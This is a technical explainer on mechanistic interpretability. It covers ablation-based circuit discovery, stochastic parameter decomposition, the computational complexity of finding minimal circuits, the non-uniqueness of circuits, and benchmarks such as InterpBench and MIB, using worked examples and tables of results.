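On the input (1, 0), A contributes (1, 2), B contributes (5, 0) and C contributes nothing, so the outputs are 6 and 2. A has to stay whole because it supplies the second output. B can shrink to a fifth of its size, since 1 + 5 × 0.2 is still 2. C doesn't matter. The causal importances are therefore 1, 0.2 and 0. The table shows the masks they allow and one random draw.

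| Subcomponent | g | Allowed masks | Random r | Mask m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | exactly 1 | 0.7 | 1 + 0 × 0.7 = 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |

The new matrix is A + 0.6B + 0.3C, or (4, 1), (2, 5). Two entries of W have changed, from 6 to 4 and from 12 to 5. But on this input the outputs are now 4 and 2. The first is still at least 2 and the second is still exactly 2, so the divergence is zero.

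The causal importances are different on the input (0, 1). A and C together produce the second output, 2 + 10 = 12, so both need a g of 1. B contributes nothing, so its g is 0.

### Why the masks are random

A simpler method would set each mask to g itself and penalise g. That would be an ordinary search for the largest ablation, with the same weakness when parts cancel. In the four-unit network, whose output is 3m₁ + 2m₂ − 2m₃ + 0m₄, it would drop units 2 and 3. In SPD, a g of 0 for both units would give them separate random masks, so their contributions would almost never cancel exactly, and the average squared error would be 0.67. With average squared error, p = 1 and a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the total is lowest when g is 0.95, 0.88, 0.82 and 0 for units 1 to 4. SPD therefore keeps most of the first three units and drops only unit 4, which has no effect on the output.

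Random masks also help with training. In APD, only the selected parts receive a gradient. In SPD, a subcomponent with a g of 0 has an average mask of 0.5, so it still affects the output, and training can correct it if it is wrong.

Splitting an important subcomponent into pieces raises the penalty. If SPD replaces the subcomponent with two halves, both are needed in full to preserve the output, so each has a g of about 1 and the penalty doubles for any value of p.

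Random sampling, however, practically never tests what happens when all the unneeded subcomponents are gone. If just 20 subcomponents have a g of 0, the chance that all their masks fall below 0.1 in the same draw is 1 in 10²⁰, and there can be thousands of unneeded subcomponents. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026, the loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place, 2.84 with random masks, and, as mentioned earlier, 2.94 with every subcomponent of zero importance removed. These gaps are larger than they look, because the model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its original training computation and 2.94 after about 12%. The 2026 method adds masks chosen by an adversary to find harmful combinations that random draws miss.

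SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models and is easier to tune than APD, but it still requires choosing β₃. In one of those models, many subcomponents were active when one was enough if β₃ was too low. If it was too high, the importances fell well below 1 and the outputs became inaccurate. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that at least some subcomponents have an importance of 1 on most inputs.

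They also worry that the small networks receive too little information. A subcomponent can respond strongly to an input without affecting the output, because a later layer cancels or ignores it. A network that reads only V_c · a can't detect this, so it may mark subcomponents as important when they aren't. They suggest giving it information from the whole model, but De Cao and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a predictor that can read later layers has some of the benefit of hindsight. Random masks offer some protection, since they would also have exposed the mistake in the digit task, where the answer sometimes changes if the 8s fade at random while the 1s stay.

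SPD also needs varied data, because it learns the subcomponents as well as the masks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small with only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. It warns that when the data uses only a small part of a model, training can add new computation to the unused components. The resulting circuit might be smaller, but the original model wouldn't have contained it.

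### Why not mask neurons or heads?

Learning subcomponents takes much more work than masking neurons or heads, which already exist. The advantage is that subcomponents can capture a mechanism spread over many neurons and can separate mechanisms that share a neuron.

Suppose two neurons receive a + b and a − b, where a and b are unrelated features of the input. Their weights form a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). When only a is present, both neurons are active, so a mask on neurons has to keep both. The same is true when only b is present, so the two inputs get identical masks. But the matrix is the sum of two subcomponents, one with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), which handles a, and one with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1), which handles b. A mask on these subcomponents has to keep only the one that handles the feature present in the input.

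Attention heads have the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention subcomponents in their 2026 language model typically span several heads but have specific roles. For example, two subcomponents in one layer together detect "it" followed by a form of the verb "to be".

The table shows how many subcomponents that model uses in each layer. A subcomponent counts as live if its average causal importance is above one in a million.

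| Layer | Live subcomponents | Average number used per position | Share of live ones used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |

Each subcomponent has either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 205 used at a typical position together have between 1.1% and 2.8% as many numbers as the 24 matrices.

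Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents still took part in two unrelated computations, one when V_c · a was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The penalty on g does little to separate two mechanisms that are never needed on the same input, because one shared subcomponent has the same total importance as two separate ones. Their 2026 method therefore adds a second penalty, which penalizes each use of a subcomponent more heavily the more often it is used across the batch. This favours two separate subcomponents over one that handles both mechanisms, though they say they aren't confident that this penalty is the best choice.

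### How much of a large model can be skipped?

Engineers have tested the same idea on much larger models, because skipping unneeded parts saves computation. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran language models with 30 to 175 billion parameters twice on each input. They recorded which attention heads and MLP neurons produced large outputs in the first run, then used only those in the second. On average they could skip up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons, and the models performed about as well as before. Different inputs needed different heads and neurons.

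Running the whole model first to find the necessary parts saves no computation, so they trained small networks to predict them. Accurate predictions required the context as well as the current token. The residual stream changes slowly from layer to layer, so the predictors could run slightly ahead of the model. They couldn't use information from later layers, which hadn't run yet. The resulting system more than halved the time the largest model took to produce text.

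Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU, so their neurons are rarely at exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore removed the smallest activations. They kept the largest ones until their sizes added up to a fraction p of the total. If the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and p is 0.8, this rule keeps the 5 and the 3. They then measured the largest share of activations they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the model's accuracy on standard tests. The table shows this share for MLP neurons in Google's Gemma 3 models, before and after training to follow instructions.

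| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 84.1% |

Larger models could generally lose a larger share, although the trend was less regular in the Qwen models. The share also varied considerably between tasks. Szatkowski and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because they used one simple rule for every layer and trained no masks. However, a model can keep 99% of its accuracy even when its output probabilities change substantially, so the share might be smaller under a limit on KL divergence.

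The 27B model has 1.3 million neurons (62 layers of 21,504 each), so removing 74.1% of them still leaves about 345,000 active for every token, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

Skipping other activations as well, including the inputs to each matrix, seems harder. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) reports that removing small activations throughout a modern model reaches 40–50% sparsity with little loss of accuracy.

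Models with ReLU or similar functions can skip much more. *BitSparse* (2026) measured Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU, and found that 92.7% of its MLP activations were exactly zero on average. Replacing any subset of these with zero changes nothing. Replacing them with their neurons' mean activations could still change the output, since a neuron's inactivity can carry information.

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, went further by training models with ReLU and a small L1 penalty on the activations. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty cut the average number of neurons active per token from 911 to fewer than 30, out of 5,632 in each layer. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. A capable model can therefore work with very few neurons at a time, but this doesn't show that ordinary models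 do, because the penalty shaped how the network learned.

The number of active neurons also depended on the token. It was lowest for pieces of web addresses and for word beginnings like "doesn", where the next token is easy to predict. It was highest for informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", and for the first few tokens of a text, where there is little context. Within a layer, the token with the most active neurons often had more than ten times as many as the average token.

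## Can the largest ablation be computed, and is there only one?

None of the searches described so far guarantees that its kept set is the smallest possible. One sure method is to try all 2ⁿ ways of switching n components on or off. A network with 34 neurons has 17 billion masks, and testing them all would take about five hours at a million tests per second. At the same rate, testing every mask for 72 components would take 150 million years. For GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, the number of masks has more than 9,600 digits.

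Even if only a few components need to be kept, there are a huge number of candidate sets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, and there are 1.75 quadrillion ways to choose ten of these 156 components. The search could still be fast if kept sets have some structure that lets an algorithm skip most candidates, just as a navigation app finds the shortest route between two cities without checking every route.

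### Smallest and irreducible sets

The simplest shortcut is greedy removal, the one-at-a-time search that ACDC uses. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a tiny network to show how far the resulting set can be from the smallest. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

- A outputs x₂.
- B and C both output x₁.
- D and E both output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 if they are the same.
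- F always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and 0 otherwise. B and C cancel each other, as do D and E, so the output is always x₂.

A greedy search can remove F, but after that, removing any single component changes the output on some input. The search therefore stops with five components left, whatever order it tries them in, even though keeping only A would preserve the output.

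There are only 64 masks here, so we can check them all. Sixteen of them preserve the output on every input, and they illustrate four different meanings of "minimal":

| Kind of kept set | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| smallest | no set that works has fewer components | A |
| irreducible | no smaller set that works is contained in it | B and D |
| locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | A, B, C, D and E |
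| quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its components breaks it | all six |

Five of the sixteen sets are irreducible: A alone, and the four pairs that combine B or C with D or E.

Greedy removal does better if adding components to a working set never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass then returns an irreducible set. The search keeps a component only if removing it breaks the set that remains at that point. Removing that component from the smaller final set must also break it. If it didn't, adding the other components back would turn a working set into a broken one, which monotonicity rules out. The six-component network isn't monotonic, because A works alone but A and B together don't.

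Even with monotonicity, an irreducible set may not be the smallest. Suppose a neuron fires if its inputs add up to at least 4, and three units supply 4, 2 and 2. A search that tries the largest unit first removes it, because the other two still add up to 4. The search then has to keep both of those, although the largest unit alone would have been enough.

### How hard is the problem in general?

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out which versions of the problem an algorithm could solve efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. They studied multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as the components, and mostly used zero ablation.

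Their basic question is whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one input. This problem is NP-complete. We can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding one in every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The table lists this result and some related ones.

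| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| find a circuit of at most u neurons that works on one input | NP-complete |
| find one that works on every possible input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still |
| count the circuits of at most u neurons that work on one input | #P-complete, so also intractable |
| find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| find an irreducible circuit of any size for one input | unknown |
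| find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input | efficient |

A single circuit that works for every possible input is harder to find because even checking a proposed circuit is hard. Testing it on one input takes one run, but there may be far too many inputs to test them all. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some circuits pass tests on a dataset and then fail elsewhere.

Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard in general. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses. Similar limits apply to algorithms that use randomness or are allowed to fail on a few inputs. All these results rest on standard assumptions, such as P ≠ NP. The problem also stays hard for shallow networks and for small circuits. Trying every set of u neurons in a network of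 n neurons takes roughly nᵘ tests, and probably no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every case.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find by bisection. The search orders the neurons and removes them from the front. The circuit works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Halving the range each time finds such a point in about six tests for 34 neurons. However, the rest of the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC, which runs in polynomial time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits and unlikely to find the smallest ones.

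These worst-case results show that no efficient method is likely to work on every network, including networks built to be difficult. A trained network could be much easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the mixed record of circuit searches so far is evidence against it. They also require the circuit's output to match exactly, and they leave open whether tolerating a small change would make the problem easier. The results are relevant to searches for neurons in language models because transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons.

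Results were encouraging in at least one case, a network that computes shortest paths through a graph. *MINAR* (2026) searched this network's computation graph, which has 18,240 edges, and all but one of the scoring methods it tried found the 10-parameter circuit that theory had predicted to be optimal. The circuit's loss was slightly lower than the full network's. But this network learned a known algorithm with a very compact solution, which is probably not typical of language models.

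The one-input problem is NP-complete, so we can translate it into a type of logic puzzle called SAT. Existing SAT solvers can't be fast on every puzzle, but they often handle large ones well, which makes them a practical option between trying every possible ablation and relying on a greedy search.

### Circuits with guarantees

Most searches check a kept set on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a kept set works on every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most 0.01 in each pixel. They use neural network verification, which calculates limits on what a network can output over the region.

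The method joins the full network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. A verifier then tries to prove that their logits for the correct class never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A greedy search removes a component only if this proof succeeds.

They compared this with a greedy search that checks only the sampled images, using groups of three images and zero ablation. The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) in the others. The fourth column shows how often the ordinary circuits worked across the whole region.

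| Network | Components | Kept by ordinary search | Works across region | Kept with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Circuits with the guarantee have at most about three more components on average, but finding them takes far longer than the ordinary search, which finishes in under a second. The guarantee also covers only tiny changes to the image. When the range covered for the digit network grew from 0.01 to 0.05 per pixel, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons, which is most of the network. The tolerance was fairly loose, at 2 logits for the digits and 5 for the traffic signs.

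Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works for the whole range of replacement values that the ablated components take on nearby images. For the digits, these circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation. That may be because activations from a nearly identical image still carry most of the information about the original. The circuits grew when the nearby images were allowed to differ more from the original.

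This kind of test can also be monotonic. Adding a component to the circuit restores its true value, which was already one of the replacement values covered by the proof, so the proof also covers the larger circuit. But the argument assumes that the components' possible values can occur in any combination. Neurons in the same layer respond to the same input, so many combinations probably can't occur in a real network.

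If a test is monotonic, we can also prove that a circuit is the smallest. A set of components is a blocking set if removing it breaks the network. Every working circuit must include at least one component from every blocking set. In the example with units of 4, 2 and 2, removing the largest unit along with either of the others stops the neuron from firing. The smallest set that includes a unit from both of these blocking sets is the largest unit alone, which is also the smallest circuit.

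Finding all the blocking sets can take exponential time, but finding some of them gives a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets among the 6,579 sets of up to three neurons in the digit network. In some runs the greedy circuit matched this limit, so it couldn't have been any smaller.

Nobody can yet do this for a language model. The largest of these networks had 72 components, and Hadad and colleagues say that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers.

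### Several equally small answers

Even a perfect search might not give a unique answer. Suppose two units both output 5, and the next component takes the larger of the two values. Ablating either unit to zero leaves the maximum at 5, but ablating both lowers it to 0. There are therefore two smallest kept sets, each containing one of the units, and both meet the definition of maximal ablation equally well.

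If a network has ten such pairs, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest sets, each with ten units. Two sets chosen at random share five units on average. No unit belongs to all 1,024, so keeping only the units common to every set would leave none.

Earlier studies have found many explanations that fit equally well, including in small networks. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, several circuits can have zero error, one circuit can have several interpretations, and several algorithms can match the same network. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, call this non-identifiability, meaning that the observations are not enough to determine a single explanation.

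*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that we should expect this in large models, because they contain so many sets that some must give almost the same output by coincidence. Suppose 30 connections each add between 0 and 1 to a logit. They have about a billion subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 30. If we divide this range into steps of 0.001, each step contains an average of about 36,000 totals. The paper's proof assumes that contributions simply add up, as they do here, and it ignores normalisation. A set also has to match on many prompts at once, which rules out most coincidences, but a real model has far more than 30 connections.

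The paper also searched for different circuits directly, by adding a penalty to DiscoGP for reusing connections from a circuit already found. On IOI, this produced two circuits in GPT-2 small with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the correct answer on every prompt, and they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

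### How much do circuits vary between runs?

Random starts alone also produce very different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran DiscoGP 20 times on IOI without the extra penalty. The circuits had 987 connections on average and nearly perfect accuracy. Altogether they used 6,560 different connections, only 20 of which appeared in every circuit.

The few connections that the circuits share matter a lot. When the paper repeatedly took the overlap of circuits found with the penalty, 11 connections were enough for over 90% accuracy with everything else set to zero. Three connections, forming a chain from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, were enough for 86.7%. This suggests that most of the 987 connections in a typical circuit contribute little, and that circuits can share the important connections but overlap very little because the rest differ.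 The small overlap therefore doesn't show that the model has 20 separate ways of doing the task.

According to the paper, even this core isn't indispensable. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, though removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, about chance, and a search that had to avoid all three found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. But the search did find good circuits without them when it handled each of the two name orders separately. So the core seems to be important for a single circuit that handles both orders.

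The circuits also vary less when the test is stricter, because a stricter test rules out more alternatives. The paper ran Edge Pruning with different random starts and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. When the search tried to match the model's full output distribution, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.34. When it only had to get the right name, the lowest overlap was 0.064.

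Changing the data can have similar effects. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of ablating each connection in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found that it varied widely across prompts. An average over a limited sample is therefore uncertain, and a cutoff can turn small differences in the averages into large differences between circuits. They recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits change.

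*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reduced this variation with a different attribution method that was about equally faithful. It also found that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so some apparent instability may come from mixing several tasks in one dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied more of the analysis, including the ablation method, the metric and the prompts. Its circuits were more consistent than chance, with an instability score of 0.27 compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, but it tested only one model on one task.

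*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that its circuits stay stable under limited changes to the dataset. Across 40 random seeds, overlaps were above 0.95 even for the least stable image classes. This stability makes results reproducible, but it doesn't rule out other circuits that work equally well, since a search can reliably return the same one of several.

When the kept set from a gradient-trained mask passes the test after rounding, its size is an upper limit on the size of the smallest passing set. If one seed returns 400 connections and another returns 300 that pass the same test, the first set wasn't the smallest, and the second may not be either. More seeds can lower the upper limit, but proving that no smaller set exists requires a lower limit, such as the one from blocking sets. If two seeds return different sets of the same size, both could be smallest.

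## Do masks recover mechanisms that are known in advance?

Nobody knows how an ordinary trained model does a task, so if two searches return different circuits, we can't look up which one is right. Circuits that researchers worked out by hand can also be wrong. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested the handmade IOI circuit by replacing the components of GPT-2 small, one at a time, with their activations from another prompt. Some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP block changed the model's answer on 99.9% of prompts, yet the circuit omits that block because the researchers who found it only studied attention heads. A search that correctly keeps the block could therefore score worse when compared with the handmade circuit.

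The alternative is to build a network around a mechanism we chose ourselves, and see whether a search finds it.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights without any training, so we know which connections carry out which step. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, their mask search over connections, on two of these models. One has two layers and runs the x-counting program mentioned earlier, and the other has three layers and reverses a list. With zero as the replacement value, the search recovered both circuits exactly.

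These recoveries are perfect, but the two cases are easy. The result also depends on zero ablation, since Miller and colleagues showed with the x-counting program that resampling gives a different correct circuit. The list-reversing model also took some tuning. The penalty was easily too weak or too strong until Bhaskar and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps, instead of the 720 that the other model needed. It's easy to tell when the settings are right if the circuit is already known, but on an ordinary model a researcher would have only the circuit's size and its divergence to go by.

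Compiled models are also very unlike trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero, and that these models use only a small portion of their activations for the task. Replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing, so a search can discard much of a compiled model without affecting its output.

### Transformers trained to contain a circuit

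InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain a chosen circuit while otherwise resembling ordinary networks. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a compiled program, and for the last it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Each part of the circuit gets its own place in the new transformer, usually a head or an MLP block. Training then has three aims:

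- The transformer should give the right answer on normal inputs.
- If a part of the circuit receives the value it would have on a different input, the transformer's answer should change exactly as the program's does.
- If a component outside the circuit receives its value from a different input, the answer should stay the same.

An earlier training method lacked the third aim, and Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit then did some of the circuit's computation. With all three aims, the weights look much more natural than a compiled model's. In one comparison, the divergence from the distribution of a trained model's weights was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the InterpBench version.

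They tested five searches on 16 of the models. Each search ranks the connections and is scored by AUROC, the chance that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC, the one-at-a-time search, did best. The table shows how often a randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn score from each other method, counting ties as half. Integrated gradients, in the last row, refine attribution by averaging the gradient over several points between the altered input and the original.

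| Other method | ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| attribution | 91.0% | 0.00006 |
| masks on nodes | 74.2% | 0.0004 |
| masks on connections | 54.1% | 0.028 |
| attribution with integrated gradients | 55.5% | 0.099 |

Both kinds of mask are versions of subnetwork probing, the method of Cao, Sanh and Rush. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is better than either. For masks on nodes the gap is large, partly because the scoring counts a connection as kept whenever both its ends are kept. These masks therefore can't remove a connection without removing one of its ends. For masks on connections, 54.1% is close enough to 50% that I'd call the two methods equal for practical purposes.

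Very small gradients in the benchmark's models may also have hurt the masks' performance. The gradients may be small because training continued until every intervention gave the right answer. Unlike ACDC, mask training depends on gradients, so the comparison may not apply to models with ordinary gradients.

The planted circuits are imperfect too, because components outside them can still affect the answer. Training intervened on only one outside component at a time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all of them with their averages at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Some outside components affected the answer even when they alone were set to zero. A search that used zero ablation and kept one of these would be marked wrong for keeping something the network needs. For 69 models added later, training replaces a random selection of outside components together,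 which makes them less likely to act as backups for each other.

### Planted features in toy models

These tests all use components that already exist, such as heads and connections. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) has to learn its components as well as its masks, so Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on toy models where they could work out what the components should be.

The simplest one squeezes five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them:

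output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. Most features are absent from any given input, so the network can represent all five with two numbers without too much interference. If only the third feature is present, the network needs only the third column, so the right decomposition has one subcomponent per column. Of the 20 subcomponents available, SPD used five, each matching one column, and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

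The table shows how closely the subcomponents matched the planted columns in this model and three variants. Cosine similarity compares their directions, and the length ratio is 1 when a subcomponent and its column have the same length.

| Toy model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 numbers | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 numbers | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra matrix | 1.000 | 0.992 |
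| 40 in 10, with an extra matrix | 1.000 | 1.031 |

SPD's predecessor, APD, had a length ratio of about 0.9 on the first two models. The parts must add up to the original weights, so if the right part is 10% too short, other parts have to supply the missing 10% and end up containing pieces of unrelated mechanisms. APD shrinks its parts because it penalises the size of their weights to keep them simple. SPD penalises causal importance instead, which doesn't depend directly on a subcomponent's length.

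The extra matrix in the last two models is an identity matrix, which passes the compressed numbers on unchanged. Almost every input needs all of it, so splitting it finely has no benefit. The smaller identity matrix has rank two, and SPD split it into exactly two subcomponents, although more were available. APD didn't find the right mechanisms in these models.

In a harder toy model, 50 neurons have to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate features. APD and SPD both found 100 parts in the matrix leading into the neurons, one per feature, each spread over many neurons. In the matrix leading out, APD found roughly one part per feature, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together and so seemed to form a single mechanism.

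Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which of these answers was correct. They now favour SPD's and attribute APD's to a badly chosen k, the number of parts allowed per input. This is reasonable, since SPD reproduces the neurons' contributions more accurately. But they relied partly on SPD's own results to decide the correct answer for this matrix, so the matrix is not an independent test of SPD.

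Bushnaq and colleagues also tested models with the neurons spread over two or three layers. SPD again found subcomponents for each feature, whereas APD struggled with more than two layers. But SPD's results depended somewhat on the random start, and in the two-layer model the subcomponents' contributions were slightly too large, for reasons they couldn't explain. They also used the known answer to group the subcomponents into mechanisms, which an algorithm would have to do in a language model.

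### Induction heads and two facts in GPT-2 small

In November 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extended SPD to transformers. SPD's original predictor uses only one position at a time, so it can give the same importance to both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", even if only the second affects the next word. The new version adds a small attention network so the predictor can also use other positions.

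The first test was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks. It reads a sequence such as "k d S f b a S" and has to predict the token that followed the first S, here "f". This takes two steps:

1. In the first layer, "f" attends to the S before it and records that it comes after an S.
2. In the second layer, the last S attends to "f" and copies it.

A head that performs the second step is called an induction head. SPD recovered both steps. Each layer has a query, a key and a value matrix, and five of these six matrices used only one subcomponent each, mostly at the expected positions. The second layer's value matrix used 11, about five at a time. This makes sense because the matrix has to carry the identity of one token out of 128, which is hard to do with a single direction.

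The match was less close inside the first layer. With only the needed subcomponents in place, the output was almost perfect and the second layer's attention diverged from the original by 0.002, but the first layer's diverged by 0.385. This may be harmless if the differences are at positions that the answer doesn't depend on, but a good output score isn't enough to tell whether they are.

The second test used GPT-2 small and the two sentences about Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. SPD found 96 active subcomponents. Three of them, all in the first MLP block, were each specific to one athlete: one for "obe", one for "Bryant" and one for "Woods". Removing the directions matching one athlete's subcomponents from the original weights made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence. When prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited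 model still output "Tiger Woods".

This intervention on the original weights is a better check than the decomposition's own output. Still, nobody knows where GPT-2 stores these facts. Earlier work had placed facts nearer the middle layers, and a later study found that one can edit a fact somewhere the network doesn't store it. The count of 96 also leaves out some computation, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still runs and spreads its attention evenly.

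### Statistical tests for circuits

When the mechanism isn't known, researchers can at least test whether a circuit has the properties that a correct one should have. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts. The test allows the circuit's share to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
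- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, they add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

They applied the tests to six published circuits, two of them from Tracr models.

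| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the two above them come from much smaller transformers. Although the IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed, they were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

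The equivalence test is a little odd because it counts how often the circuit outscores the full model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 2 above it on half the prompts and 2 below it on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real one.

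The damage from removing a circuit was also an unreliable guide. For IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the circuit's activations with those from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing all of the model's activations. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared search methods on trained models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and the benchmark replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from an altered prompt.

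It then calculates each circuit's faithfulness f, which is 0 for the fully ablated network and 1 for the full model, and combines the results over all sizes k:

CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk.

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they overshoot the full model's performance. CMD measures the distance from the full model, so lower is better. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 2 at every size, its CPR would be 2, which is good, but its CMD would be 1, which is poor. CMD is the relevant score for maximal ablation because the aim is to preserve the full model's output.

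The table gives CMD for three combinations of model and task. The last column gives the AUROC, where higher is better, on an InterpBench-style model with a known IOI circuit. Exact patching ablates every connection separately and measures the effect. Uniform gradient sampling, from Li and Janson, is the only method here that trains masks.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
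|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues rank integrated gradients on the inputs first on average. Uniform gradient sampling, the mask method, is competitive, but it needs so much memory that they could run it only on the smaller models, so there is little evidence for its ranking.

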